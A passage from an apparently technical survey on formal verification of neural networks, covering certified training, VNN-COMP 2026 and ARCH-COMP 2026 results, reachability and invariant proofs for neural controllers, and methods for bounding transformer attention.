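The loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss on any perturbed version of the image, and the image is certified once every mⱼ is positive. Training to reduce this loss improves both the predictions and the proofs.

Many of the most successful methods use intervals to compute mⱼ, even though tighter bounds are available. One reason is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to u, DeepPoly switches the lower line from 0 to x when u passes 1, so a tiny change in the weights can drop the unit's lower bound from 0 to −1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, which makes them easier to optimize.

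The other reason is that training makes the network easier to bound. Intervals widen with the absolute size of the weights and ignore cancellation, so the loss favors networks with small weights and few unstable units. Every verifier does well on such networks, so developers can train with loose bounds and then verify the finished network with tight ones.

The same pressure limits what the network can learn and lowers its ordinary accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives current figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. Alpha-beta-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

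| Largest change per color value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Classifiers trained only for accuracy get more than 95 percent of these images right. Certification against changes of 2/255, which are hard for a person to see, therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and certification against changes of 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty. Progress has also been slow. Mirman and colleagues give 60.5 percent as the best certified accuracy in 2021.

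The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrow network's. But if all the unresolved images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the narrow one 72.6 percent. The wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property in a shared specification language and a time limit. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 report lists 13 tools, compared with seven in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The regular track had 3,373 instances, and an extended track of less popular benchmarks had 245.

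A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for an unknown verdict, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The competition organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. They generally don't know the right answers beforehand, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample. When tools disagree, a claimed violation counts only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property.

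SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if the range it found looks safe. This is testing, and its developer calls its proofs high-confidence but unsound. On an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, it got all 60 instances right. On a benchmark of image generators, it got 19 right and 2 wrong, and the penalty for wrong answers brought its total to minus 110 points.

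Alpha-beta-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 and no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, was third with 1,813.6.

The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on the regular track, as percentages of each benchmark's instances. It omits SoundnessBench, a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where the tool gave its only wrong answer.

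| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68k–76k | 61.5 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Networks from certified training | – | 45.0 | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5M–3.8M | 63.5 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9M–1.8M | 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6M–1.1M | 13.9 | 70.6 | 15.6 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6M | 69.5 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
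| YOLO object detection | – | 91.7 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Image generators | 0.5M–68M | 38.1 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Power grid control | 4k–680k | 89.9 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5M–7.4M | 93.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| VGG-16 | 138M | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17k–67M | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33k–37M | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 0.1M–1.5M | 80.7 | 19.3 | 0 |
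| Distorted handwritten digits | 342k–855k | 88.9 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Relusplitter | 13k–625k | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60k–262k | 72.6 | 27.4 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203k | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Encoded logic formulas | 100–35k | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13k | 74.7 | 25.3 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4k | 38.7 | 61.3 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1k–4k | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
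| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 0 |

It proved 59 percent of the properties in the regular track, found counterexamples to 35 percent and left 6 percent unresolved. It also got the maximum score on all six extended benchmarks.

The benchmarks' designers chose the instances, often to make them difficult, so these percentages don't estimate how often a typical property holds or how often a verifier succeeds. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. For the networks from certified training, they deliberately included 18 instances, out of 60, that had timed out before. ACAS Xu is a better guide to progress because its main properties date from 2017. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each.

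Comparing SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, with alpha-beta-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much precision branching recovers. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, with and without optimized slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. It proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139, but on malware detection they proved 120 and 121, so the simple bounds are nearly sufficient for some networks. Part of the overall difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

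### Why a network with 138 million parameters can be easy

VGG-16, an image classifier, has the most parameters of any network in the competition, but alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 27 seconds. The other three took around 18 minutes each, and neither PyRAT nor NeuralSAT, another leading tool, solved any of them.

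Most of the parameters do little to make verification harder. About 124 million of them are in three fully connected layers that contain only 8,192 ReLUs in total. Adding weights to a sum requires more arithmetic but does not make linear bounds less precise.

A verifier loses precision at unstable ReLUs, and changing a few pixels makes few ReLUs unstable. VGG-16's first layer has about 3.2 million ReLUs, each connected to a 3-by-3 patch of pixels. A pixel lies in at most nine patches, and the layer applies 64 filters to each patch, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 ReLUs. The effect spreads through later layers, but a small change usually doesn't move a unit's input across zero. Units that stay on or off remain exact, as do max-pooling units (which output the largest of several inputs) when the same input stays largest. The verifier has to relax or split only the rest. If every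 pixel can change substantially, far more units become unstable and the network becomes much harder to verify.

Conversely, a network can become harder to verify while still computing the same function. The Relusplitter benchmark includes networks that its designers rewrote in this way to have more unstable ReLUs. One way to do this is to replace a value x with 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x. If x ranges from 0 to 2, a value that needed no relaxation now passes through two unstable units. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances in the benchmark, but PyRAT solved only 94.

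Parameter counts are a poor measure of difficulty. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input region, and five tools solved every instance. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, but they had the largest share of instances that alpha-beta-CROWN left unresolved. A claim that a verifier "scales to" some number of parameters means little without the size of the input region, the number of unstable units within it, and the margin by which the property holds.

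## Reachable sets and invariants for policies that act over time

The properties in the last section each concern a single pass through a network. One benchmark property for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, requires the network to output a turn command whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy that property and still let the aircraft collide, because the turn may be too slow or the network may cancel it a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analyzed the policy and its environment as a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation, and found collisions.

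### One step of the loop

Let x be the state of the system, π the policy, and w a disturbance such as the cart's slip. The environment model is a function f that gives the next state, f(x, π(x), w). The reachable set Sₜ contains every state the closed loop can be in after t steps. A verifier computes a sequence of sets A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, where A₀ contains every allowed starting state and

f(x, π(x), w) ∈ Aₜ₊₁ for every x in Aₜ and every allowed w.

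If Aₜ contains Sₜ, then Aₜ₊₁ contains Sₜ₊₁, so by induction every computed set contains the true one. The system is safe up to the horizon if none of the computed sets intersects the unsafe set.

The simplest way to compute the next set of states is to bound the policy's actions over Aₜ with a network verifier, then apply the dynamics to every combination of a state in Aₜ and an action within those bounds. This is sound, but it pairs some states with actions that the policy takes only in other states. The crude calculation for the cart failed to produce a proof for this reason.

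Physical systems also move between decisions. If a drone's controller updates its commands every 0.1 s, a proof that covers only the update times can miss a crash between them. A continuous-time verifier has to enclose the whole motion during each control period.

### Why errors accumulate

Suppose the dynamics rotate each point in the plane by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the start set is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is the same square with its corners on the axes, at distance √2 from the origin. The smallest axis-aligned box that contains it runs from −√2 to √2 in each direction. If the verifier stores that box and rotates it again, the next box runs from −2 to 2. Each step multiplies the width by √2, so after ten steps the box is 32 times too wide, although the true set stays the same size.

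The arithmetic is the same as for the layers in the last section that mixed two variables, but a loop can run for many more steps than a network has layers. Dividing the motion into shorter steps makes the problem worse. Each turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, so making the same total turn of 450 degrees in 100 steps of 4.5 degrees leaves the box about 1,400 times too wide.

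Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Zonotopes avoid it in the example because a rotation is an affine operation, which they represent exactly. Most real dynamics also contain products, sines and other nonlinear terms that bend a set, and a zonotope can't represent the curved result exactly because its sides are flat.

Polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets because they allow powers and products of noise symbols, which range between −1 and 1 as in ordinary zonotopes. For example, the polynomial zonotope (e₁, e₁²) is exactly the arc of points (x, x²) with x between −1 and 1. An ordinary zonotope needs a second symbol to enclose x², as in (e₁, ½ + ½e₂), which covers the whole rectangle around the arc. Taylor models similarly describe each variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that encloses the error.

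Both methods have to replace functions such as the sigmoid with a polynomial and an error bound. Most tools use a Taylor expansion around the center of the current set, which is very accurate near the center but may be useless farther away. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree makes it wider still. The function is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary number 0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only within a distance of 0.2. Chebyshev polynomials approximate the function over the whole interval at once, and their enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor expansions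 have the same problem with sigmoids, and the sharper the sigmoid, the narrower the sets they can handle. On some closed loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials gave a proof where the verdict had been unknown.

Another remedy is to bound the policy and the dynamics jointly over many steps. The verifier treats the whole run as one computation, with a copy of the policy at each step, and substitutes linear bounds backward until only the starting state remains. In the rotation example, the ten turns combine into one turn of 450 degrees, which maps the square onto itself, so the bound is exact. With a nonlinear policy, the verifier still has to relax each unstable ReLU, but it keeps track of how the variables depend on one another from step to step.

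### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify continuous systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The systems have at most 12 state variables, and the controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The time horizons range from under a second to 40 seconds.

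The table shows how long each of three tools took to prove a selection of the properties. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
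| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | unknown |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller start set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

In the quadrotor benchmark, a small drone has to settle at a given altitude from anywhere in a range of starting positions and velocities. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the dynamics, had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, with ordinary zonotopes for the network, and could prove the property only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables. No tool is best on every benchmark. CORA could not reach a result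 on the double pendulum, where the other two tools proved the property.

The docking benchmark has only four state variables, but no tool has solved it in its original form. Although CORA's simulated runs look stable, its computed reachable set grows so rapidly that the verdict is unknown. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. The start set also leaves very little room for error, since at its nearest corner, 99 m away, the spacecraft may start at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach proved the property only for half the original range of starting velocities.

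The cart-pole controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 s, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved that the controller works, but only after the start set was shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency is the cause, since every decision adds some error.

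The two navigation controllers are the same size and steer the same robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single states, and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster. For the ordinary controller, CORA had to keep splitting the set of starting states.

These networks are tiny compared with VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. In the image benchmark, the verifier follows a small change through the network once, whereas in a closed loop it has to enclose every possible starting state and then carry the result through the policy dozens or hundreds of times. The list of properties that the tools can prove has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes for the double pendulum instead of 40.

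Two of the results also depend on the details of the environment model. In VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, the network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The specification covers all of them, but the tools simplified the problem by using a fixed rule for the pilot's choice. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

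The other case is a pendulum that has to swing into a safe range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does so with a controller that updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, and it correctly found that with such a controller the pendulum arrives too late.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the branch-and-bound search from single networks to complete runs. Its verifier, CLIPPER, encloses the dynamics between linear bounds so it can treat them like another kind of network layer. If the bounds for a run are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron in any copy of the policy or divide the range of a state variable at any step.

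Unlike ordinary input splitting, this method can also split a set in the middle of a run. This helps because a set may start small and become hard to bound only when the vehicle begins to turn. With a limit of 96 pieces, allowing splits at any step gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start set.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Of the eight properties that hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five. On a car-like unicycle model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. OvertPoly, an earlier verifier that also analyzes the whole loop but uses an integer programming solver, took more than an hour. CLIPPER still stores each reachable set as an upright box, and its developers suspect that the wrapping effect slows it down whenever the vehicle turns.

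No tool proved the quadrotor property in this test, although CORA proves the continuous-time version. The discrete version replaces the drone's smooth motion with a sequence of straight steps, so it is a different system, and a proof for one does not apply to the other.

### Working backward from a collision

A verifier can also work backward from the unsafe set to find the states that could lead there. On each step, the cart from the first section moves half the distance to the wall and may slip 0.1 m forward. It can hit the wall on the next step only if it is at most 0.2 m away, and within two steps only if it is at most 0.6 m away. The forward calculation placed the cart between 0.85 and 1.65 m from the wall after two steps. These ranges don't overlap, so the two calculations together prove that the cart is safe for four steps, although each covers only two.

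For a safety proof, the backward set must also be an over-approximation, because it has to include every state from which the system may reach the unsafe set. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires an under-approximation instead, containing only states from which the system reaches the goal under every possible disturbance.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. Going backward through a neural network takes a lot of computation, so FaBRIC does it only for the last part of the horizon. In the unicycle benchmark, it covers 47 steps forward and three backward. With the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FaBRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the vehicle reaches its goal and 409 seconds to prove that it avoids the unsafe states. On an easier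 benchmark, FaBRIC was about three to five times slower than forward analysis because the backward steps took more time than they saved. On a benchmark that controls the orientation of a rigid body, it was faster for the safety property and slower for the goal.

Bak and Tran used a purely backward method for ACAS Xu. The prototype they studied consists of 45 small networks that replace a lookup table a thousand times larger. Once a second, one of the networks advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing.

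One method first simplifies the policy by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. Every state in a grid cell then leads to the same advice, which the verifier can find by running the network once. It never has to bound the network's outputs, so the network's size and architecture hardly matter. But the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of state variables, which limits the method to systems with few of them.

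The search starts from all states in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation. For each possible piece of advice, the verifier calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the network on the cells in that region and keeps those where the network would have given that advice. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, which proves that the collision can't happen, or until it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That distance is outside the system's operating range, so the verifier has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

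A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. When they restricted the speed of the aircraft carrying the system, they proved the rounded version safe. That proof covers the original networks only if the aircraft's software also rounds its inputs.

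The analysis favors the system. It assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows advice immediately and exactly. It also checks for collisions only once a second. A safety proof under these assumptions would be weak evidence that real flights are safe, where intruders turn and pilots hesitate. The collisions the analysis found are stronger evidence, because a system that fails under ideal conditions can't be safe in an environment where those conditions can occur.

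### Proofs without a time limit

Most of the certificates so far hold only up to a finite horizon, but many specifications have no time limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while people are using it. Extending a forward calculation one step at a time cannot prove such a property, because the calculation always covers a finite number of steps. If the backward search for ACAS Xu runs out of earlier states, it proves that no path of any length leads to the collision. In theory that search could go on forever, though Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

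A verifier can also prove safety with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe forever. To show that no step leaves the set, the verifier needs to examine only one step from any state in it.

The original cart has no such invariant, since it can hit the wall on the fifth step. Suppose its policy instead moves it half the distance to a point 1 m from the wall at each step, backing up if it is too close. From a distance x, the next distance is (x + 1)/2, plus or minus 0.1 m. If x is between 0.8 and 6 m, the next distance is between 0.8 and 3.6 m, which is within the original range. That range also contains the start set of 4 to 6 m, so the cart never hits the wall.

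Finding the invariant is harder than checking it. A natural approach is to compute one step, add the new states to the old range and repeat until nothing changes. For this cart, the lower end of the range goes from 4 to 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85 m. It approaches 0.8 m but never reaches it, so the calculation doesn't stop.

Cousot and Cousot's 1977 theory solves this with widening, which jumps past the values that the calculation is slowly approaching. In the simplest form, the verifier substitutes infinity for any bound that keeps moving. The calculation then always stops, but here the result includes every state beyond the wall, so the verdict is unknown. The verifier can instead try a list of round numbers first. If it jumps to 0.5 m, one step maps the range from 0.5 to 6 m into the range from 0.65 to 3.6 m, which lies inside the original range, so the proof is complete. The invariant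 is larger than necessary, but that doesn't matter as long as it excludes the wall.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A range is too simple to describe an invariant for most systems, so engineers often use a function, which may be a neural network.

A barrier function h is positive or zero on the set that the system should stay in and negative outside it. Let h′(x) be the rate at which h changes as the system moves through state x. The condition is that, for some positive number α,

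h′(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

The system may approach the boundary, but h has to fall more and more slowly as it does. At time t, h is still at least h(0)e^(−αt), where h(0) is its starting value, so h never becomes negative.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step. It therefore proves that the system converges to the target, as well as that it stays safe.

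With disturbances, the system may only come close to its target. For the improved cart, let V be the distance from the 1 m mark. Each step halves V, and slip then adds at most 0.1 m. Li and colleagues give a general rule: if disturbances add at most ν per step and ρ is at least ν/κ, the system can't leave the region where V is at most ρ. For the cart, ν/κ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so once it is within 20 cm of the mark, it stays there. If it starts 5 m away, it is within 21 cm after ten steps.

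Checking these conditions is a task for an ordinary network verifier. The policy, the dynamics and V together form one computation, and the verifier has to prove an inequality about its output. Since only one step is involved, errors can't accumulate over time. The difficulty is that alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, while the region where V is below ρ usually has a curved boundary. Requiring V to shrink throughout a surrounding box B would often fail, because the policy may behave badly in the corners. Li and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove, for every x in B, that at least one of two statements is true:

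- V(x) ≥ ρ
- the next state lies in B, and V has shrunk by at least the fraction κ.

States outside the curved region satisfy the first statement automatically. For states inside it, the second statement guarantees that the next state is in the region too.

In continuous time, the condition involves the gradient of V, which alpha-beta-CROWN computes with extra nodes in the same graph and bounds in the usual way. Close to the target, V and its rate of change are both almost zero, so even slightly loose bounds would prevent a proof. The verifier therefore leaves out a small neighborhood of the target and proves that the system enters that neighborhood and stays there.

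The last section's table includes two VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks of this kind, LSNC-ReLU on the stability of a drone controller and cersyve on safety certificates for controllers. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled every instance of both. A counterexample in these benchmarks is a state where the proposed function violates its condition. It doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because a different function might still provide a proof.

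Someone must first propose the function, which Akinwande and colleagues note is often difficult. If the function is poorly chosen, the proof fails even for a safe controller. Reachability analysis needs no such guess, but it usually covers only a limited time horizon and has an error that can grow with every step.

### Training a policy together with its proof

Developers can train the controller and the function together. One common method alternates between searching for states that violate the condition and retraining on them. This removes the violations it finds, but the resulting networks may still be hard to verify.

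Certified training works for controllers as well as for image classifiers, but a controller's state space is usually too large for a single bound to be useful. Li and colleagues cover the space with boxes and compute a bound for each. They train the controller to improve the bounds on boxes where the condition is still unproved, and split any box whose bound doesn't improve. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the resulting controller took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

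CAROL, a reinforcement learning method introduced by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri in 2023, learns a model of the environment along with the policy. In each round of training, it applies abstract interpretation to that model to bound how badly the policy could do if an adversary slightly altered its observations, and it trains the policy to improve both this bound and its ordinary reward. The resulting certificate is a lower limit on the total reward, so it rules out a harmful outcome only if that outcome would push the reward below the limit. The certificate also depends on how accurately the learned model describes the real environment.

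## Bounding attention in transformers

The controllers in the last section are small networks, mostly weighted sums with fixed weights followed by simple activation functions. An agent that runs on a language model has a transformer as its policy. Transformers also use attention, which computes its weights from the input and applies them to other quantities that depend on the same input. A verifier therefore has to bound products in which both factors vary.

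### One attention head

A transformer represents each word or image patch as a token, which is a vector of numbers. An attention head updates one token with information from the others. Suppose it is working on token i, and the tokens' vectors are z₁, …, zₙ. The head has three matrices that stay fixed after training. It uses them to compute a query q = W_Q zᵢ and, for every token j, a key kⱼ = W_K zⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V zⱼ. It then computes

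sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √m

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

y = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

where m is the number of entries in the query. The first line gives each token a score. The second line, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output y is the average of the values under those weights.

A specification usually concerns one number computed from the output, such as the difference between the scores the head gives two possible next words. If hⱼ is that number for the value vⱼ, then the number for the head's output is a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ.

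A verifier can lose precision at each step of attention. The score multiplies a query by a key, and a change to the input can change both. The softmax makes every weight depend on every score. The final average multiplies the weights by values that also vary with the input. Before these steps, layer normalization subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which adds squares, a square root and a division.

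### Multiplying a query by a key

Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a verifier needs a linear upper bound on xy. Since x + 1 is never negative and y − 1 is never positive, their product is at most zero. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ 1 + x − y.

The same argument with x − 1 and y + 1 gives xy ≤ 1 − x + y.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues brought linear bounds to transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out that this verifier always uses the first kind of bound, even when the second is tighter. For example, the first bound on xy + x − y is 1 + 2(x − y), which can reach 5, while the second is 1, the true maximum.

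*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead. The standard way to multiply two zonotopes is to multiply out their noise symbols. For example, (1 + 0.1e₁)(2 + 0.1e₂) equals 2 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.01e₁e₂. The last term isn't linear, so the verifier replaces e₁e₂ with a new symbol e₃. This loses little precision when the perturbation is small, but doubling the perturbation quadruples the replaced term.

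Liu and colleagues improve on the linear bounds by using both planes. The smaller of two valid upper bounds is also valid, but keeping both planes for every product would take exponential time, as with DeepPoly's lower lines. They therefore write the smaller of A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), because verifiers already have good ways to relax a ReLU. In the example, a lower line with slope α gives

xy ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)(x − y).

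Setting α to 0 gives the first plane, and setting it to 1 gives the second. Values in between give planes that Shi and colleagues' method could not use. One version of the new verifier sets α by a simple rule, as DeepPoly does for ordinary ReLUs. The other uses an optimizer to search for the best α.

Liu and colleagues tested both on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In each of 1,400 tasks, the verifier looked for the largest distance that the vectors for chosen words could move without changing the classification. (How this distance relates to actual changes in wording is a separate specification problem.) The new bounds certified larger distances in most tasks, especially with the optimizer, but took longer to compute.

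### Solving the softmax exactly

Once a verifier has a range for every score, it must compute an upper bound on the weighted average. Suppose three tokens have fixed values 3, 1 and 0, and each e^(sⱼ) can be anything from 1 to 2. The first two weights can each reach 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. But they can't both reach 0.5 at once, because raising one score lowers the other weights.

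Raising a token's score pulls the average toward that token's value. At the maximum, every token with a value above the average therefore has its highest score and every token below it has its lowest. The verifier can sort the tokens by value and try each cutoff:

- with no score raised, the average is 4/3
- with the first raised, it is 7/4
- with the first two raised, it is 8/5
- with all three raised, it is 4/3 again.

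The exact maximum is 1.75. Finding the maximum for n tokens requires trying only n + 1 cutoffs, even though the box of scores has 2ⁿ corners.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that this procedure is exact and combine it with CROWN's bounds on the scores. They tested it on small attention networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, reading each image as 16 patches. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03, plain CROWN certified 20.3 percent of the correctly classified images and the new method 77.8 percent. With 49 patches, the figure rose from 46.5 to 92.5 percent. The gains were smaller on harder tasks. With all ten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.02, certification rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent. On pictures of clothing, with a complete block, including the layers after attention, it rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent of all test images.

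Even with the extra work, the new method took less than a tenth of a second per case in the small tests, while branch and bound took more than four minutes.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better if it knows only the range of each score, so any tighter bound has to use relationships that the ranges leave out. Suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, and a second has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −1 and 1. The second token's weight is at most 0.73 and its value is at most 2, so the ranges alone bound the attention output at 1.46. But the weight is highest at t = 1 and the value is highest at t = −1, so the two can't peak together, and the output's true maximum is about 0.57.

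### Why a changing query makes the problem hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty in bounding attention comes from the product of query and key, not from the softmax, although the softmax looks like the most complicated part.

If the query is fixed, each score depends on one token only, and the exact worst case is computable. To find out whether the head's result can reach some level λ, multiply the inequality through by the softmax's denominator. The result is at least λ exactly when

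e^(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + … + e^(sₙ)(hₙ − λ) ≥ 0.

Each term now involves a single token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results without losing precision. If the total is negative, no input reaches λ. Repeating this for different values of λ narrows down the true maximum.

In the example with t, the first token contributes −λ. The second contributes e^t(1 − t − λ), which is largest at t = −λ, where it equals e^(−λ). The largest total is e^(−λ) − λ, which is zero at λ ≈ 0.567.

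The same method can handle word substitutions. If each of 20 words can be any of ten synonyms, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences, but the verifier can fix the query's word and solve the problem exactly, once for each of that word's ten candidates. This works directly only for heads in the first layer, because in later layers each token depends on all the words, so the tokens no longer vary independently.

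When the query and a key both vary over boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. Suppose every entry of two vectors u and w lies between −1 and 1, and the score is a weighted sum of the products uᵢwⱼ. The highest score always occurs at a corner, where every entry is −1 or 1, and there are 2¹²⁸ corners if each vector has 64 entries. Choosing the signs that maximize the score can encode the standard NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

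Even approximate bounds can be hard to compute. Ataei considers two-token heads whose score can vary by between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can bound the result of every such head to within 1/200 of the range over which it varies. A second limit, on estimating the highest possible score, depends on the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026, so this limit now also depends only on P ≠ NP.

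These are worst-case theorems about boxes, and a trained head may be much easier to bound. The difficulty also depends on the shape of the input region. If the two tokens range over balls centered at zero and their values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute. For balls with more tokens or with varying values, the complexity is still unknown.

### Separate maxima and one joint maximum

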